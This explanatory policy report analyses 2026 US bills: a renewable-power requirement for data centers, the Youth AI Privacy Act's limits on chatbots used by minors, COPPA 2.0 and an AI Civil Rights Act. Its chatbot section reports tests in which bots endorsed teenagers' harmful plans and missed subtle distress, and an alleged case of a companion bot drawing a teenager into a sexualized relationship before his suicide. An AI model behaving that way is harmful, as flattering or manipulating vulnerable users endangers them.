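The renewable requirement applies to data centers that connect to the high-voltage transmission grid. From two years after the law's passage, a new one would have to cover 100 percent of its peak demand. If its peak were 200 megawatts, and the percentages all referred to peak demand, the company could do it like this:

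| Method | Limit | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to a federal fund | At least 10 percent | At least 20 |
| Renewables or batteries on the site | At most 20 percent | At most 40 |
| New renewables or batteries elsewhere in the same grid region, or efficiency offsets | The rest | 140, with the minimum payment and the maximum on site |

A company that built no power supply on its own site would need 180 megawatts of the kind of supply in the table's last row. That supply must be new and built specifically for the data center, so the company couldn't buy the output of an existing wind farm, which would leave other customers with less.

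The offsets are for technology that gets more power through the grid, such as better conductors, or sensors that show when a line can safely carry more. The draft allows them in one paragraph but omits them from its list of ways to comply. Markey would have to fix that before a company could rely on them.

The Department of Energy would run the fund and spend the money in the region it came from, mainly to help low-income communities get rooftop solar and similar equipment. A company would pay the megawatts' "monetary value", which the draft doesn't define. At the latest capacity price of $325 per megawatt per day, 20 megawatts would cost about $2.4 million a year. At the full wholesale price of power in the first half of 2026, they would cost about $20 million a year if the data center ran around the clock.

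The draft sets a minimum share for the fund but no maximum. It calls for "a combination" of methods, but a company might build a token solar array and pay into the fund for nearly all the rest. Paying for the full 200 megawatts at the capacity price would cost about $24 million a year, a small sum for a data center of that size. The requirement would then work more like a tax than a duty to add supply.

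Existing data centers would have much longer to comply. They would have to cover 40 percent of peak demand by 1 January 2030, 70 percent by 1 January 2035 and all of it 20 years after the law's passage. "Existing" includes any site that connects during the first two years, so developers would have a strong reason to connect before that period ends. If the law passed on 1 January 2027, a data center that connected on the last day of 2028 would have until 2047 to reach 100 percent, while one that connected a day later would have to cover 100 percent from the start.

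### What the brackets leave open

Markey put several choices in brackets. The most expensive is whether the new supply must match the data center's electricity use "hour-by-hour" or "day-by-day".

Constant use of the 140 megawatts in the example would come to 3,360 megawatt-hours a day. PJM's solar farms produced 21.4 percent of their theoretical maximum in the first half of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026), so the company would need about 650 megawatts of solar panels. With daily matching, that would be enough on an average day, because the surplus at noon would count toward electricity used at night.

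With hourly matching, the company would also have to supply power at night. To get through 14 hours without sun, it would need batteries that hold nearly 2,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $490 million at an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour. It would need more batteries to get through several cloudy days in a row. Adding wind power would reduce the cost, since wind also blows at night.

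Hourly matching would help other customers more, though. Under daily matching, the data center would still draw on the region's other power plants every night, and PJM would have to pay to keep them available. Since PJM sets capacity prices by the hours when supply is tightest, a large solar farm without batteries would do little to hold those prices down.

Another bracket concerns the 20 percent on-site limit, which could refer to peak demand or total energy use. In the example, the limit is 40 megawatts if it is based on peak demand and 960 megawatt-hours a day if it is based on energy use. The energy-based limit would allow about 187 megawatts of solar panels if the company had the land.

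### What data center companies could object to

Timing would be a serious problem for data center owners. A company can have a data center running in two to three years, while planning and permits alone for wind, solar and battery projects take two to eight years, according to Lahvis and colleagues. A finished data center might have to wait for its renewable supply, or its owner would pay into the fund instead.

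Companies could also ask why nuclear power doesn't count. Markey's office promises "clean energy" in the agenda, but only wind, solar, geothermal, hydropower and batteries qualify under the draft. Nuclear plants run day and night with almost no carbon emissions, so they would suit hourly matching well. If the aim is to keep bills down, even a new gas plant would help, but it would earn no credit under the draft. A company could reasonably say that Markey makes cheap power and clean power each harder to get by pursuing both with the same rule.

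The duty to pay for everything a data center needs "indirectly" may also be too broad. A new power line often serves homes and factories too, so it isn't obvious why one customer should pay for all of it.

The binding cuts are less radical than they may sound. In July 2026, PJM announced its own plan for a registry of large users whose power it could cut during a shortage (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). A group of state lawmakers, the PJM Legislators Collaborative, wants data centers that haven't brought their own supply to lose power before other customers do. But Markey's draft also bans new diesel storage for new data centers, and most data centers use diesel generators when they leave the grid. New data centers would need batteries or gas, or would have to slow their computing, which is easier when training an AI model than when answering millions of users.

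### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The largest companies already accept that they should pay. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, to pay for the grid upgrades, and to keep paying for both even if they don't use the electricity. They also promised to hire locally and, whenever possible, to make their backup generators available in a shortage. In July, 23 governors and 187 utilities and data center developers joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'* (2026).

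The pledge and Title II have similar terms on paying for infrastructure. The pledge lets companies choose any kind of power plant, which would avoid some of the delays, and its promise to pay for unused power is clearer than anything in Markey's draft. But it has no penalties and names nobody to check whether companies comply. President Trump nevertheless wrote in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) report in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* that energy market experts told them the plan would not shield households.

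Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, goes further and says companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, Utility Dive reports. Even a company that pays for its own lines and power adds to the demand forecast, which raises the price everyone pays in the capacity auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts, so other customers would not pay for data centers that never open.

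Title II doesn't require the separate auction either. Its entry and exit fees might make the forecasts more accurate, and new supply would ease the shortage, but PJM could still buy capacity for future data centers and charge all customers for it. Markey could prevent this by having Title II direct FERC, which already has to approve PJM's auction rules, to require the separate auction.

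## What would chatbots be forbidden to do with users under 18?

The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit what a chatbot may retain about a user under 18 and ban several features that encourage minors to keep chatting. It would also ban companies from advertising to minors in chatbots, profiling them or training AI models on their data. Markey rewrote much of his March 2026 bill for the August markup. Before approving the new version, the commerce committee removed the 30-day limit on the memory a parent can allow and took away parents' right to sue.

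The bill covers almost any software that answers in natural language and simulates personal interaction. This includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, companion apps in which users talk to invented characters, and perhaps a shop's customer service bot.

### The March and August versions

Markey left the hardest questions to the FTC in the March text, then answered them himself in his August substitute.

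| Subject | March 2026 | August 2026 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each session and at least every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation, and on return to one after 24 hours away |
| Memory | Current session only, for a period that the FTC would set | Current session only, which ends 12 hours after the last message or 3 days after it began |
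| Parents' control over memory | None | Can extend a session to at most 30 days |
| Rewards, notifications and similar features | FTC must ban them within a year | The bill bans them itself |
| Advertising, profiling and training | Banned | Banned |
| FTC guidance on when a company "knows" a user's age | Within 180 days | None |
| Lawsuits by parents | Allowed | Allowed |

LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that Markey agreed to drop the FTC's rulemaking. An FTC opposed to the law therefore couldn't stall it by writing the rules slowly. But if 12 hours turned out to be a bad choice, Congress would have to pass another law to change it. The substitute also has no start date, so companies would have to comply from the day the president signed it.

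The substitute's schedule for reminders is much weaker. Under the March text, a teenager who chats for two hours would have seen at least four. Under the substitute, a teenager who returns to the same conversation every day would see only one, at the start of that conversation. A teenager who opens a new conversation for each homework question would see one every time, though she is probably much less attached to the chatbot.

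### A teenager's week

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday afternoon that her best friend has stopped speaking to her. She stays in the same conversation all week, and her parents haven't changed the settings.

| When she writes | Longest gap before a message | What the chatbot may use | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. | None | Everything since Monday, 4 p.m. | Yes |
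| Tuesday and Wednesday, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 10 hours | Everything since Monday, 4 p.m. | No |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. | 10 hours | Everything since Monday, 4 p.m. | No |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. | None | Only what she has written since Thursday, 4 p.m. | No |
| Friday, 4 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 19 hours | Only what she has written since Friday, 4 p.m. | No |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | 50 hours | Only what she writes on Sunday | Yes |

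The three-day limit takes effect at 4 p.m. on Thursday, even though she is mid-conversation. After that, the chatbot can't take into account that she lost a friend unless she mentions it again. Messages from the chatbot don't count toward the 12 hours, so a company can't extend a session by having the chatbot write to her.

The company could let her parents lengthen both periods so that the chatbot remembered the whole week, but it wouldn't have to. If it did, it would first have to get their verifiable consent, explain the risks and offer a range of lengths. It couldn't turn the longer memory on by default or make it a condition of using the chatbot.

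### The dispute over memory

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, objected to the 30-day maximum. He accepted a default period but wanted parents to be able to choose any length, or opt out of automatic deletion. At the markup, he argued that long memory can help with language learning, for example, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). Markey replied that a chatbot with endless memory can deepen a child's attachment to it and make its safeguards less effective. Cruz's amendment passed 15 to 13 along party lines, LaCasse reports.

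Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports instead that the 30-day cap survived. That appears to be a mistake, because K-12 Dive also reports that parents could opt out of the cap, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists Cruz's amendment among those adopted.

Cruz has a good point about schoolwork, because the bill's definition of personal data includes anything a user types that the company can link to a person or a device. With most accounts, that would include an algebra exercise. The chatbot would have to forget which equations a student got wrong as well as whom she had fallen out with. A narrower rule could let it remember lessons and forget private matters, but teenagers often mix the two, and somebody would have to decide how to separate them.

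More seriously, the limit has no exception for safety. If a boy wrote on Monday that he wanted to die and came back on Friday with a vague question about painkillers, the chatbot could not use Monday's message when it answered. The substitute elsewhere lets companies use minors' messages to address "identified risks of harm", but the memory rule doesn't include this permission. Read literally, the rule would even stop a company from using a birth date given at sign-up to choose safer answers for a 13-year-old. Markey surely doesn't want that, and one more sentence in the bill would fix it.

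The limit also covers only the use of old messages. The substitute does not require companies to delete anything, though SAN's *The privacy paradox* describes the bill as restricting the storage of long-term chat histories. Companies may still use old messages to test for risks to users, so they have a reason to keep messages that hackers could steal.

### Features that keep minors chatting

The substitute bans five kinds of feature for users whom a company knows to be minors:

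- rewards for using the chatbot often or for a long time
- badges and other visual awards for the same thing
- notifications and push alerts, except for the required reminder
- messages that the user did not prompt, or "any form of solicitation of engagement"
- signs that imitate a person, such as typing bubbles or an indicator that the chatbot is online

Most of this is clear enough for a company to follow, but the wording about soliciting engagement is unclear. It plainly covers a companion chatbot that writes "I miss you" at midnight, but it might also cover a tutoring chatbot that asks whether the student would like to try another problem, as good tutors routinely do. The ban on notifications has no exception for those a teenager has asked for, such as a reminder to revise before an exam.

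Nothing on the list limits how long a minor may chat, although the bill's findings include a warning that safeguards get worse over long conversations.

### Advertising, profiling and training

The advertising rule bans all advertising to minors in a chatbot, although news reports often describe it as a ban on targeted ads. It also covers product recommendations when a financial link between the company and the seller materially affects them. A chatbot could still suggest a calculator to a student if the maker hadn't paid for the suggestion.

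The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues that ads in chatbots are especially hard for children to recognize. In a letter for 15 organizations, EPIC (2026) points out that a chatbot can put facts, opinions and paid promotion into the same answer in the same voice. On a website, a child can learn that the box on the right is an ad. EPIC also argues that without advertising, companies would have less reason to make chatbots addictive. That effect would be weaker for a company funded by subscriptions, which also earns more when users are attached to its product.

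The ban on profiling would stop a company from sorting minors by personality or behavior. It too has no exception for safety, so it might prevent a company from flagging a user as a suicide risk.

The training ban does have an exception. Companies couldn't train models on minors' data or pass the data to others for training, but they could use it to find and address risks of harm to users. In *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, calls this exception vague and expects it to lead companies to collect even more data from young people. The wording is loose, since almost any improvement to a chatbot could count as making it less harmful. But some exception seems necessary, because a company can hardly teach a chatbot to recognize a 14-year-old in trouble without looking at how 14-year-olds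 write.

### Who could take a company to court

Under Markey's substitute, the FTC and state attorneys general could sue a company that broke the rules. Parents could also sue, and might win compensation, punitive damages and their legal costs.

The committee removed parents' right to sue under the Act, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), though EPIC still welcomed the vote to advance the bill. Families would then depend on public officials to enforce the Act, but they could still sue under other laws, as several already have.

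The substitute would leave in place any state rule that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the Act. The March text worked in much the same way but explicitly overrode conflicting state laws. The committee also adopted three amendments from Republicans Ted Budd and Cynthia Lummis. Its announcement lists the amendments but doesn't describe them, so other parts of the substitute may also have changed.

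### How would a company know who is under 18?

All the rules on design and data depend on the company's "knowledge" that a user is a minor, which includes what it actually knows and what is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The test is whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known, given all the evidence. If a girl writes that she is in ninth grade and her mother won't let her go to a party, the company should probably treat her as a minor. A single question about algebra wouldn't be enough, since it might come from a parent or a teacher.

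Markey's bill explicitly does not require companies to verify ages or collect any age information they don't already collect. EFF thinks many would do so anyway. Its article *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* (Daly, 2026) says the bill has "massive data security implications" because it protects only certain users. To apply special rules to minors, a company has to tell them apart from adults, and the surest way is to check everyone. Adults would then have to hand over an ID, a face scan or bank records to use a chatbot, and hackers have already broken into several age verification providers. EFF would rather give every user the same privacy protections, so that companies wouldn't need to know anyone's age.

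The knowledge standard is a partial answer. A company that has no good reason to think a user is a minor breaks no rule by treating him as an adult, so it doesn't need to check everyone's age to comply. It might prefer to know less, because an age check that identifies a minor also creates duties toward him. According to SAN, other critics of the bill worry that companies will claim ignorance.

Both predictions could come true, for different companies. A small companion app might avoid asking users' ages. A large company with millions of teenage users would have a strong reason to sort users by age, because it could hardly claim not to know it had them, and it wouldn't want to give up advertising and long memory for its adult customers. Some companies are already separating minors from adults without the bill. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from how they use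 it, and adults whom it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Character.AI, a companion app, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. The bill might therefore add less to the pressure for age checks than EFF fears, though it would add some.

The substitute made the standard harder to follow by dropping the FTC's guidance, which was to include examples. It also gave companies a new reason to check identities, because a company that lets parents agree to a longer chatbot memory would have to verify their consent.

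Some privacy groups support the bill partly because it doesn't require age checks. SAN reports that Morgan Wilsmann of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, praised it for avoiding "untenable age-verification requirements". Public Knowledge agrees with EFF that such laws should protect everyone. But Collins and Wilsmann (2025) write in *The Kids Aren't Alright Online* that legislators seem determined to protect only children, so the group has tried to show them how to do that well. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the bill "a more appropriate approach" but wanted more work on the knowledge standard, according to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach*.

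EFF's proposal is better for privacy and would make the argument about age unnecessary. It would also be much harder to pass, because companies would lose a large part of their advertising and training data instead of a small part. Congress has failed for years to agree on a general privacy law.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64 percent used chatbots and 28 percent did so every day. According to EPIC's letter, a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 67 percent of children aged 9 to 17 had used them.

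Surveys differ on how many children confide in chatbots. In the Common Sense survey, 37 percent of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32 percent of all children in that age group. Pew found that 12 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Differences in the questions explain at least some of the gap, since a child can mention a bad day without wanting support. Common Sense also found that 42 percent of daily users thought it would be hard to give up AI for a month. That may be a sign of dependence, but it could also mean that they find AI useful.

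**Distress.** In 2025, researchers from Common Sense and Stanford Medicine tested chatbots as emotional support for teenagers and rated the risk "unacceptable", SAN reports. The chatbots handled direct statements such as "I want to die" but consistently failed when distress was subtler or emerged over time.

The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tried something similar that year with ten therapy and companion bots. He posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked every bot to support two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The bots supported 19 of the 60 proposals, and no bot opposed all six of the proposals it received.

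These tests show that chatbots can fail badly, but they don't measure how often real teenagers come to harm. Adults wrote the conversations to find weaknesses, and companies have since replaced many of the models. There is also some evidence that chatbots help. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, about 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those had found it helpful. But a teenager may find advice helpful because it agrees with him, which is what worried Clark.

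The evidence on memory is mixed. Making chatbots forget after three days could help if long familiarity weakens their safeguards, but if they already miss distress that emerges over time, it could make them miss more of it. Congress would learn more from a trial that compared the same chatbot with and without long memory than from any of these studies. The bill would authorize $50 million a year for four years for broader research on how technology affects children's health.

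The boy in Markey's agenda is Sewell Setzer III, who died in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* drew him into a sexualized relationship over several months and urged him to "come home" moments before he killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

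Markey's bill would have helped only in part. A reminder would probably have done little, because Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. The limit on memory might have mattered more, since the chatbot would have lost track of the relationship at least every three days. But neither version bars a chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old or specifies how it must respond when he mentions suicide. SAN writes that Markey's bill would make companies detect talk of self-harm and alert parents, but SAN seems to have confused it with Cruz's.

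### The objections to rules on design

Markey may have left out rules on content because they are the hardest to defend under the First Amendment. EFF argues that his design rules are vulnerable too, because they limit how companies present information and how teenagers receive it. It adds that federal courts have largely blocked similar state laws, including those in California, Texas and Arkansas.

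The Texas example in EFF's letter is a poor one, because it relies on a brief EFF had joined in a case about age checks for pornography, and the Supreme Court ruled for Texas in that case in 2025. That ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots, since chatbot features such as typing bubbles have little in common with pornography. In the Setzer case, the judge declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The bans on advertising and on training with minors' data look safer from legal challenge than the ban on notifications, because they mainly regulate business practices. If a court struck down one rule, a clause in the bill would keep the others in force.

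The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to this kind of regulation on practical grounds. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent suicides and other tragedies show a need for rules but warns lawmakers not to copy failed ideas from social media, such as age checks for all users, reliance on warning labels and bans on targeted advertising. Instead of an ad ban, Ambrose would have companies disclose paid content. EPIC's argument about ads seems stronger, at least for younger children, who often don't understand such disclosures.

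ITIF's most useful idea is a "child flag", a signal to apps that parents could turn on when setting up a child's phone or computer. Ambrose wants it mainly to block age-restricted content, but it would also suit Markey's bill, because a company that received it would know the user was a minor without asking anyone for an ID. It wouldn't help children whose parents never turned it on, and they may be the ones who most need protection.

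The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also opposes the bill. It wants parents to stay in charge, using the tools they already have, Broadband Breakfast reports. But parents can't use those tools to stop a company from training its models on a child's messages unless the company lets them.

### The rival CHATBOT Act

Cruz prefers to give parents more control. He introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026 with the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and the Republican John Curtis, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4407* (2026), and the committee approved it on the same day as Markey's bill. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open their own account. Parents could limit time and memory and turn off notifications, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT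 Act* summary. Unlike Markey's bill, it would also, by Cruz's account, require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep obscene material from minors, refer suicidal minors to crisis services and alert parents who have a family account. Teenagers would have less privacy within the family, because parents could get a "full record" of their conversations, as EFF objects. A gay teenager with hostile parents might have good reason to fear that. Markey's substitute bars companies from using a minor's messages for anything except answering the minor and dealing with risks of harm, so a company that gave parents the full record under Cruz's bill could be violating Markey's.

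## What would COPPA 2.0 change about children's data?

COPPA 2.0 would apply to almost any commercial website, app or online service, not just chatbots, that collects personal data from someone its operator knows is under 17. It would extend the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers, stop companies from using minors' data to target ads at them, and let teenagers delete what a company has collected. The Senate and the House have each passed a version, and the two texts are now close. The main obstacle to enactment is a dispute over a different bill.

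### What the 1998 law requires

COPPA protects only children under 13. Before a company collects a child's personal data, it must publish a privacy notice and, with a few exceptions, get verifiable consent from a parent. Parents can see the data, have the company delete it and refuse further collection. The company must keep the data secure, and it can't require a child to give more data than is reasonably necessary to play a game or compete for a prize. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, and families can't sue under it.

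A 13-year-old has no more protection under COPPA than an adult. The law also applies only to services directed to children and to companies with "actual knowledge" that a user is a child, so a company can be better off not finding out. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, accuses platforms of "purposefully overlooking" their underage users. The FTC alleged that Google had promoted YouTube to the toy maker Mattel as a leading way to reach children aged 6 to 11, while telling another company that YouTube had no users under 13. Google settled the case for $170 million in 2019.

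The law also relies heavily on consent. If a parent agrees, a company can build an advertising profile of a nine-year-old.

The FTC has filled some gaps through its COPPA rule. It extended the rule to photos, location and identifiers that track a device across websites in 2013, and to biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints in 2025. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the 2025 changes. They now need separate consent from parents before sharing a child's data with others, unless the service depends on sharing it, and they can't keep the data indefinitely. But the FTC can't extend the rule to teenagers or drop the "actual knowledge" test, because Congress wrote both limits into the law.

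For children under 13, COPPA 2.0 would change less than some summaries suggest. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) lists location, biometrics and device identifiers among the types of data that the House version would add to the Act, but the FTC's rule already covers them. Putting them in the Act would mainly stop a future FTC from removing them from its rule.

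### What the Senate passed

Under the Senate's bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026) for 5 March, teenagers aged 13 to 16 would give their own consent, so a parent would not have to approve each app. Many would probably tap "agree" without reading anything, but the limits on advertising, collection and storage would apply whatever they agreed to. Consent would not lift the advertising ban, although the Washington Times (2026) wrote that the restrictions would cover these teenagers "unless they provide consent".

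COPPA 2.0 would bar companies from targeting ads at a particular minor, or at her phone, using her personal data, a profile of her or data about similar young people. They could still show ads that fit the page or respond to a search. They could also show ads meant for teenagers in general if they used nothing about the user except that she is under 17. A 15-year-old who searched for ways to lose weight fast could still see diet ads. The exception for searches might also cover ads in a chatbot's answer to her question, though the Youth AI Privacy Act would ban such ads.

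Markey told the Senate that a platform should not collect a minor's data that it doesn't need to provide its service, but his bill would allow more than that. Collection would have to be "consistent with the context" of the service or of the company's relationship with the user. Necessary data would meet that test, but other data could too. A social network could argue that copying a girl's contact list is consistent with helping her find friends, even though she could use the network without it. The limit on storage is stricter, because a company could keep the data only as long as it reasonably needed to provide what she had asked for.

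The "eraser button" provision would require a company to let teenagers delete the data it had collected from them and anything they had posted, though not necessarily through a button. Parents of younger children could do the same on their behalf. The company could not close an account over a deletion request if it could run the account without the data. But it would not have to remove copies that other users had reposted, or get others to delete data it had already passed to them.

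The bill never mentions AI. A company that wanted to train a model on teenagers' old messages could disclose this and ask for their consent, though it might struggle to show that its service required keeping them that long. The Youth AI Privacy Act's outright ban on such training would be much clearer, but it covers only chatbots.

### One teenager's data

Suppose a 14-year-old in a state with no privacy law for teenagers installs a free running app and enters her real birth date.

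| What happens | Federal law today | The Senate's bill |
|---|---|---|
| She signs up with her name and email address | COPPA doesn't cover her | The company must give her a clear notice and get her consent |
| The app asks for her location | The company can record it all day if she allows it | Recording her runs is fine, but recording where she sleeps would be hard to justify |
| An ad network recognizes her phone and knows she has been reading about acne | The app can show her acne ads | The app can't use this data for ads, but can show her running shoes because it is a running app |
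| She posts a photo, and a friend reposts it | The company decides whether she can delete it | The company must delete her post if she asks, but not the friend's copy |
| She stops using the app | The company can keep her data for years | The company can't keep it longer than it reasonably needs to |
| She turns 17 | Nothing changes | Her new rights end |

Even today, the company has to keep the promises in its privacy policy, because the FTC can act against deception.

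The rule in the last row looks like a mistake. The bill's wording lets only a "teen" demand deletion, and a teen is someone under 17. A 17-year-old could not make a company delete what she posted at 14, even though she might most want it deleted when she is applying to college.

### When does a company know a user's age?

If the runner had entered a false birth date, her protection would depend on what the company knew. The Senate bill would replace "actual knowledge" with the standard in the Youth AI Privacy Act, which also covers knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances. It would count heavily against the company if her profile mentioned the high school class of 2030, or if its own advertising system had guessed that she was between 13 and 17. The FTC would have to publish guidance, with examples, within 180 days of the law's passage.

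However, the evidence has to concern "a specific user", so proof that most people on an app are under 17 might not be enough. The bill covers services directed to children without requiring proof of knowledge, but it has no equivalent category for services directed to teenagers. A company could advertise an app in high schools and still argue that it didn't know a given user's age.

The House's version covers what a company actually knew or "should have known". A court would probably take this to include whatever a reasonably diligent person would have learned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). That may be slightly stricter than the Senate's wording, because a diligent company might have to follow up on warning signs, but the two tests should give the same result in most cases.

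The House's earlier bill was much further from Markey's. It would have kept the "actual knowledge" test for small companies and required large platforms to act only if they "willfully disregarded" signs of a user's age, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). To prove willful disregard, the government would probably have to show that a company believed a user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Markey called the House's bill a "weaker partisan version" in March, but that criticism no longer applies to the knowledge standard.

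### How the two chambers got stuck

The Senate voted 91 to 3 in July 2024 to pass a package combining COPPA 2.0 with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill on the design of social media. The House never took up the package. On 5 March 2026 the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 again, on its own and by unanimous consent, after Markey and his Republican cosponsor, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, spoke in favor of it.

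The House instead put its own version into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, alongside rules on social media, games, chatbots, pornography sites and data brokers. It passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, Bernard reports. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so the bill had only 11 votes to spare.

| | Senate, S. 836 | House, in the KIDS Act |
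|---|---|---|
| Children, whose parents consent | Under 13 | Under 14 |
| Teenagers, who consent for themselves | 13 to 16 | 14 to 17 |
| Knowledge of age | Actual or "fairly implied" | Actual or "should have known" |
| FTC guidance on knowledge | Within 180 days | None |
| Stricter state laws | Allowed | Allowed |
| State contract, tort and product liability law | Not mentioned | Explicitly protected |
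| Start | No delay specified | One year after passage |

The House text, in the Congressional Record (2026) for 29 June, would also protect 17-year-olds, and would let parents, not the children themselves, decide about 13-year-olds' data.

The 1998 Act blocks states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. The current House and Senate versions of COPPA 2.0 would override a state law only where it conflicts with federal law, and would let states protect minors more strongly.

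Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, argued that the House package would help social media companies get lawsuits thrown out, including suits like the ones they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the package, told the House that he meant such lawsuits to continue. The text explicitly preserves the state laws that many of these cases rest on, so Cantwell's claim seems too strong, though companies might still try to use the package as a defense.

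The House and Senate disagree mainly over KOSA. The Senate's version would give platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The House's version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial deception. If a platform kept recommending extreme diet videos to a girl with anorexia, it might breach the Senate's duty, but eating disorders are not on the House's list. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican behind the House's KOSA, nevertheless named eating disorders on the House floor among the risks his bill addresses.

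Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic sponsor of the Senate's KOSA, called it "dead in the Senate", as MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports. His Republican partner, Marsha Blackburn, treated the duty of care as non-negotiable. "Toothless" fairly describes KOSA's list of harms but not the House's COPPA 2.0, which is about as strong as the Senate's. Some House Democrats also wanted a duty of care but voted for the package anyway. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said she refused to make families wait for "a perfect bill that may never come".

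In August the Senate commerce committee approved its own KOSA, which hardened the split. By early December 2026 the chambers did not appear to have agreed on a text for COPPA 2.0 or the wider package. Markey's bill was "held at the desk" in the House from 16 March, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The House could still pass that bill alone and leave the argument over KOSA for later. House leaders may be reluctant to do so, because COPPA 2.0 is one of the best reasons for senators to accept the rest of their package. If nothing passes before this Congress ends in early January, both versions lapse.

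### What companies and civil liberties groups object to

Companies stand to lose advertising income. Markey told the Senate that the largest platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from American users aged 17 and under. His bill would put only part of that at risk, because it doesn't cover 17-year-olds and would still allow ordinary ads. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects ending the data collection to cost companies little. But its estimate, *S. 836, Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection Act* (2026), leaves out lost advertising revenue, the cost companies care about most.

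NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objects to the KIDS Act on First Amendment grounds. Its director of government affairs, Zach Lilly, called the House package an improvement on the Senate's approach but said any bill that treats legal speech as inherently harmful has the same constitutional flaw, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). This argument is stronger against KOSA than against COPPA 2.0, which restricts the use of data regardless of what an ad or post contains.

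COPPA 2.0 could still be challenged on free speech grounds. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Congress would have a stronger case than Vermont, because it would be protecting minors and building on a law that companies have followed for more than 25 years. Courts also tend to be more lenient about limits on commercial speech than on other speech. Trahan told the House that it had written its protections to last rather than be struck down the day they took effect.

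Digital rights advocates worry most about age checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Neither version of COPPA 2.0 requires age checks, but the looser test of whether a company knows a user's age could encourage them, as with Markey's chatbot bill.

Enforcement is a more practical worry. The Congressional Budget Office found that penalties under COPPA have averaged $50 million a year over the past decade. Most of that came from the YouTube case and a $275 million settlement with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. The office expects the bill to nearly double the number of young people the law covers, but it expects the FTC to add only 15 employees to supervise and enforce it, starting in 2028.

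## How would the AI Civil Rights Act deal with a biased algorithm?

The AI Civil Rights Act would make it illegal to sell or use an algorithm that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage in an important decision, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Companies would have to check for bias before they release or use the algorithm and every year afterwards, and people could sue over violations. Civil rights law already forbids much of this discrimination, but since 2025 federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rules against disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral. Those rules matter most when the discrimination comes from an algorithm, because an algorithm has no intent to prove.

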